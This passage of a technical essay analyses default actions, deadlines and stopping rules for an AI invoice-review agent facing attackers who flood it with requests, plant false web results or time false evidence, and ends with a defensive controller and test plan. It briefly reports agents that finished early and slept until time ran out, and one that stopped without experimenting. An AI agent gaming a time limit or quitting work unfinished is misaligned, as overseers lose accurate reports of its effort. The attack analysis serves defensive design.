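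If the agent takes its default action whenever it misses a deadline, an attacker may not need to plant anything to trigger that action. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran a model on one graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A fraudster could exploit this by sending many invoices at once.

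Suppose the agent leaves 50 of a company's invoices undecided in an ordinary month, and 45 of them are genuine. Paying a false invoice loses $100. Holding a genuine one costs $60 in late fees and lost discounts. A full review always gives the right result but costs $35, compared with $13 for asking a manager who already knew the answer. The table gives the monthly cost of each default, first without an attack and then with one that leaves 50 more invoices undecided.

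| Default | No attack | 50 more false invoices | 50 more genuine invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $500 | $5,500 | $500 |
| Hold | $2,700 | $2,700 | $5,700 |
| Refer to a person | $1,750 | $3,500 | $3,500 |

A company that looked only at past months would choose to pay by default, which is what a fraudster wants. Referral has the lowest cost in the worst case. But if staff can review only 60 invoices a month, the other 40 need another default. Holding them would raise the last figure in the table from $3,500 to about $4,400.

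The best choice depends on how many attacks the company expects. If fraudsters make m more false invoices end undecided, the monthly costs are

pay: 500 + 100m

refer: 1,750 + 35m

hold: 2,700.

Paying costs the least when there are up to 19 such invoices a month, referral when there are 20 to 27, and holding when there are 28 or more. With ten a month, paying by default would lose $1,500 to false invoices, but holding would cost honest suppliers and the company $2,700. Holding everything just to deny the fraudster a profit would be a mistake.

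But the number of attacks may not stay at ten. If each false invoice brings in $100 and takes $10 of effort, fraudsters have reason to send more. The company can predict the number of attacks from what the attacker gains, and the harm of each from what it loses itself. If it pays by default, it therefore has to make the attack unprofitable. It could pay undecided invoices only if they are for less than $10, with a monthly limit on the total. Better still, it could pay by default only into a bank account already on file, since an outsider gains nothing from a payment to the real supplier.

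Choosing the default at random doesn't always deter both attackers. Suppose a rival gains $15 from each delayed payment and also spends $10 per attack. The agent must pay at least a third of undecided invoices to deter the rival, but no more than 10% to deter the fraudster.

Raising the cost of the attack helps against both. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, study blockchain systems that accept a posted result by default unless someone challenges it successfully within about a week. An attacker can bribe the operators who add each block of transactions to leave out the challenger's moves. If the challenger needs N successful moves in T rounds and has a budget of D, the attacker can always win if its own budget is at least

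D × (T − N + 1)/N,

and otherwise the challenger can. With ten moves, 100 rounds and a challenger's budget of $1,000, the attacker needs $9,100. With 200 rounds, it needs $19,100. The attacker has to block nearly every round, while the challenger has to get through only ten times.

A longer hold protects an invoice in the same way only if the attacker needs further effort to block each check. Blocking a week of phone calls to the supplier would be hard, but a planted web page keeps working with no further effort. A rival who wants delay would welcome a longer hold.

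### Decisions that can't always finish on time

Even a system with a default can, in principle, fail to decide by a deadline. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, proves this with the old story of an ass that stands between two bales of hay and starves because it can't choose. If the ass starts at either bale, it stays there. Physical systems are continuous, so a tiny change in where the ass starts makes only a tiny change in where it is an hour later. As the starting point moves from one bale to the other, its position an hour later must therefore pass through every point in between. So from some starting points the ass hasn't reached either bale after an hour, and the same is true for any other length of time.

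No device can always make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. Lamport applies this principle to a driver deciding whether to cross a railway line ahead of a train. A rule to stop whenever the choice is unclear doesn't solve the problem, because the driver may not be able to decide in time whether it is unclear. Adding random noise doesn't solve it either, since noise is as likely to push the driver into indecision as out of it. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017) adds that noise makes it impossible to predict which inputs will cause a delay, so nobody can cause one on purpose.

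Computers reduce the risk by waiting. A circuit that has to decide whether a signal arrived before or after a clock tick can remain undecided. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of this falls exponentially with time, so waiting a few more ticks makes failure rarer than an ordinary hardware fault. Most steps in a program avoid the problem because their inputs are already discrete. For example, a harness that checks whether an agent has used 20 lookups compares two whole numbers, which always gives an answer.

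The agents in the long searches described earlier therefore continued for a different reason, which is that their stopping rules required it. A counter outside the model can stop them. The principle matters mainly when an answer arrives almost exactly at the deadline. The harness should then let either the answer or the default take effect, but not both. Otherwise it might pay an invoice it has just put on hold.

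A tie-breaking rule, such as "hold if the lead is zero", also gives an immediate decision. But it doesn't add evidence, and an attacker who knows the rule can aim for a tie.

Lamport also describes a driver who has to pass a tree in the middle of the road. A driver who slows down enough to stop in front of it may still take a long time to choose a side, but won't hit the tree. Placing a reversible hold on a payment likewise makes the situation safe before the agent has decided.

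### How agents behave under tight budgets

Agents vary widely in how well they keep to a time limit on their own. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4%, and typically missed by a factor of 2.9. It tended to run over short limits and stop well before long ones. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, though, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up.

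Showing an agent its remaining budget can help. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents nearly always closed a deal when they had a limited number of turns. With a limit in seconds, they often did much better if they received updates on the time left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found a similar benefit on a set of hard web-research questions. A plain agent's accuracy never rose above 30.7%, however many tool calls it could make. An agent that tracked its budget improved from 29.8% when allowed three calls to 37.4% when allowed 200.

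Agents are poor at recognising when their budget won't be enough. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models after each step how much more they would need, and all five underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as likely after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth. Even so, stopping as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

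As in the earlier search tests, agents can also stop too soon. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a research agent wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended its run after four turns without doing an experiment. Other agents settle on one interpretation early and follow it to the end. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) points out that such a run can look coherent, which is one reason the record should list what remains unknown.

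Checking the evidence before letting an agent finish prevents many early stops. *When May an Agent Stop?* tested such a check, based on certificates, on runs that began with essential evidence missing. An ordinary controller let the agent finish without that evidence in 40 of 66 runs, while the certificate check never did. The check added about one decision turn and a quarter of a cent per run. Because it can block the agent from finishing indefinitely, it still needs a budget and a default for when the budget runs out.

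### A threshold that falls at the end

An agent should require less evidence near its deadline, because fewer lookups remain that could change its decision. *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) describes how psychologists model decisions under deadlines with evidence thresholds that fall over time. In an experiment reported in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the best threshold stayed level for most of the available time and then dropped quickly.

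The invoice example follows the same pattern. If the sources are clean and the agent has no one to refer the invoice to, working backwards from the last lookup shows that it should require a lead of four with ten or more lookups left, three with three to nine left, two with two left, and one with one left. With a budget of ten lookups, this schedule earns about $66.50 on average, compared with $65 for an agent that requires a lead of four throughout and follows the majority if it runs out of lookups.

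An attacker can exploit a falling threshold by keeping the evidence balanced until the threshold is low, then tipping it with a single false result. A good default reduces this risk. If the agent can refer the invoice for $35, a referral leaves $65 of the $100 that a right decision is worth. Acting on a lead of one is worth only $60, while acting on a lead of two is worth $69. With this option, the agent should require a lead of four while it has five or more lookups left, and a lead of three while it has fewer. Once it has no lookups left, it should act on a lead of two and refer anything less.

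### The complete controller

The controller below combines these rules with the earlier ones. It never requires a lead of more than three, because its sources may not be clean.

```
lock the conditions for finishing
set aside enough budget to carry out the ending
record: action = hold, lead = 0, unknown = every condition

repeat:
    left = lookups that the shared budget still covers
    if left is 0 or the deadline has passed: stop searching
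    if the lead is 3 or more either way: stop searching
    if no usable source remains: stop searching
    if no remaining result could change the ending: stop searching

    reserve the cost of one lookup, then make it
    if it fails or repeats a known origin:
        add 1 to the failure count for that source and purpose
    otherwise:
        move the lead by 1, with the weight of the result capped
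        update the record and save it outside the model

if the lead is at least 2 for "genuine":
    pay if the bank account is on file, otherwise hold and refer
else if the lead is at least 2 for "false":
    reject the invoice and report it
else if the reviewers have room:
    hold and refer
else:
    hold until a fixed date, then send to the front of the queue
```

The harness counts lookups, tracks time and ends the run. The model chooses each lookup and reads the result, so an attacker can still mislead it about what a document says. The table shows the controller's steps for an invoice whose bank account is on file, with a budget of 20 lookups.

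| Source | Average lookups | Right | Wrong | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.8 | 75% | 22% | 2% |
| 10% false, always for the wrong answer | 8.4 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 30% false, always against the answer in the lead | 12.7 | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Coin flips | 8.5 | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| One source, fully controlled | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Many controlled sources that alternate | 20 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
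| Many controlled sources that all lie | 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The error rate is high even with clean sources because a $100 decision doesn't justify many lookups. A larger payment would justify a larger lead.

When an attacker controls the only source, the source's first result raises the lead to one, and later results add nothing because they share an origin. After four repeats, the source reaches its failure limit and the agent refers the invoice. When the attacker controls many sources that contradict each other, the agent stops searching at 20 lookups.

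The last row shows the controller's worst failure, because the controller treats the attacker's sources as independent. If the invoice is false and names a new bank account, the check against the account on file still prevents the payment, as long as the attacker can't edit the company's records.

### Testing decision quality

A test of the controller should vary the corruption rate and the budget together, because varying only one can give misleading results. *DeepStress* varied document quality under a fixed limit on searches, while *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* varied the budget without an attacker.

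An agent's score should come from the action that takes effect, even when that action is the default. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept simulated laboratory samples, with rejection as the default for late answers. At a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as the punctual ones, because the model took longest on the cases where reasoning helped most. Multiplying the share of punctual answers by the average value of all answers therefore predicted about twice the benefit that reasoning delivered. A good answer also added nothing if it matched the default.

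A right decision on the invoice scores $100, a referral scores $65 and a wrong decision scores nothing, and each lookup subtracts $1. The next table gives the controller's average score when every false result supports the wrong answer. For comparison, referring every invoice without any lookups would score $65.

| Corruption rate | 4 lookups allowed | 10 allowed | 20 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $66 | $68 | $69 |
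| 10% | $58 | $55 | $53 |
| 30% | $40 | $27 | $21 |

A larger budget helps slightly when the sources are clean but makes the result worse when they are corrupted, because the agent then wrongly decides cases it would otherwise have referred, and uses more lookups to do so. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) likewise found that more budget is not always better, and that work on the final answer can't repair a search that went in the wrong direction.

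With 20 lookups allowed, the controller does worse than immediate referral once the corruption rate passes about 3%. Above that rate, the company should refer suspicious invoices immediately if it has enough reviewers. The score falls gradually as corruption rises, which is graceful degradation, but it can still end well below the value of the default, so the plot should include a line for a system that always takes the default.

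A test on a real agent would replace the simulated lookups with documents and tools. It should include at least three attackers: one that always lies, one that reacts to the agent's lead, and one that saves its false results for the end. Each should know the default and try to make the agent fall back on it. The test should record the average score, wrong payments, referrals, step amplification, and how often the attacker got the outcome it wanted. About 400 runs per combination would be enough to measure a rate near 50% to within five percentage points.
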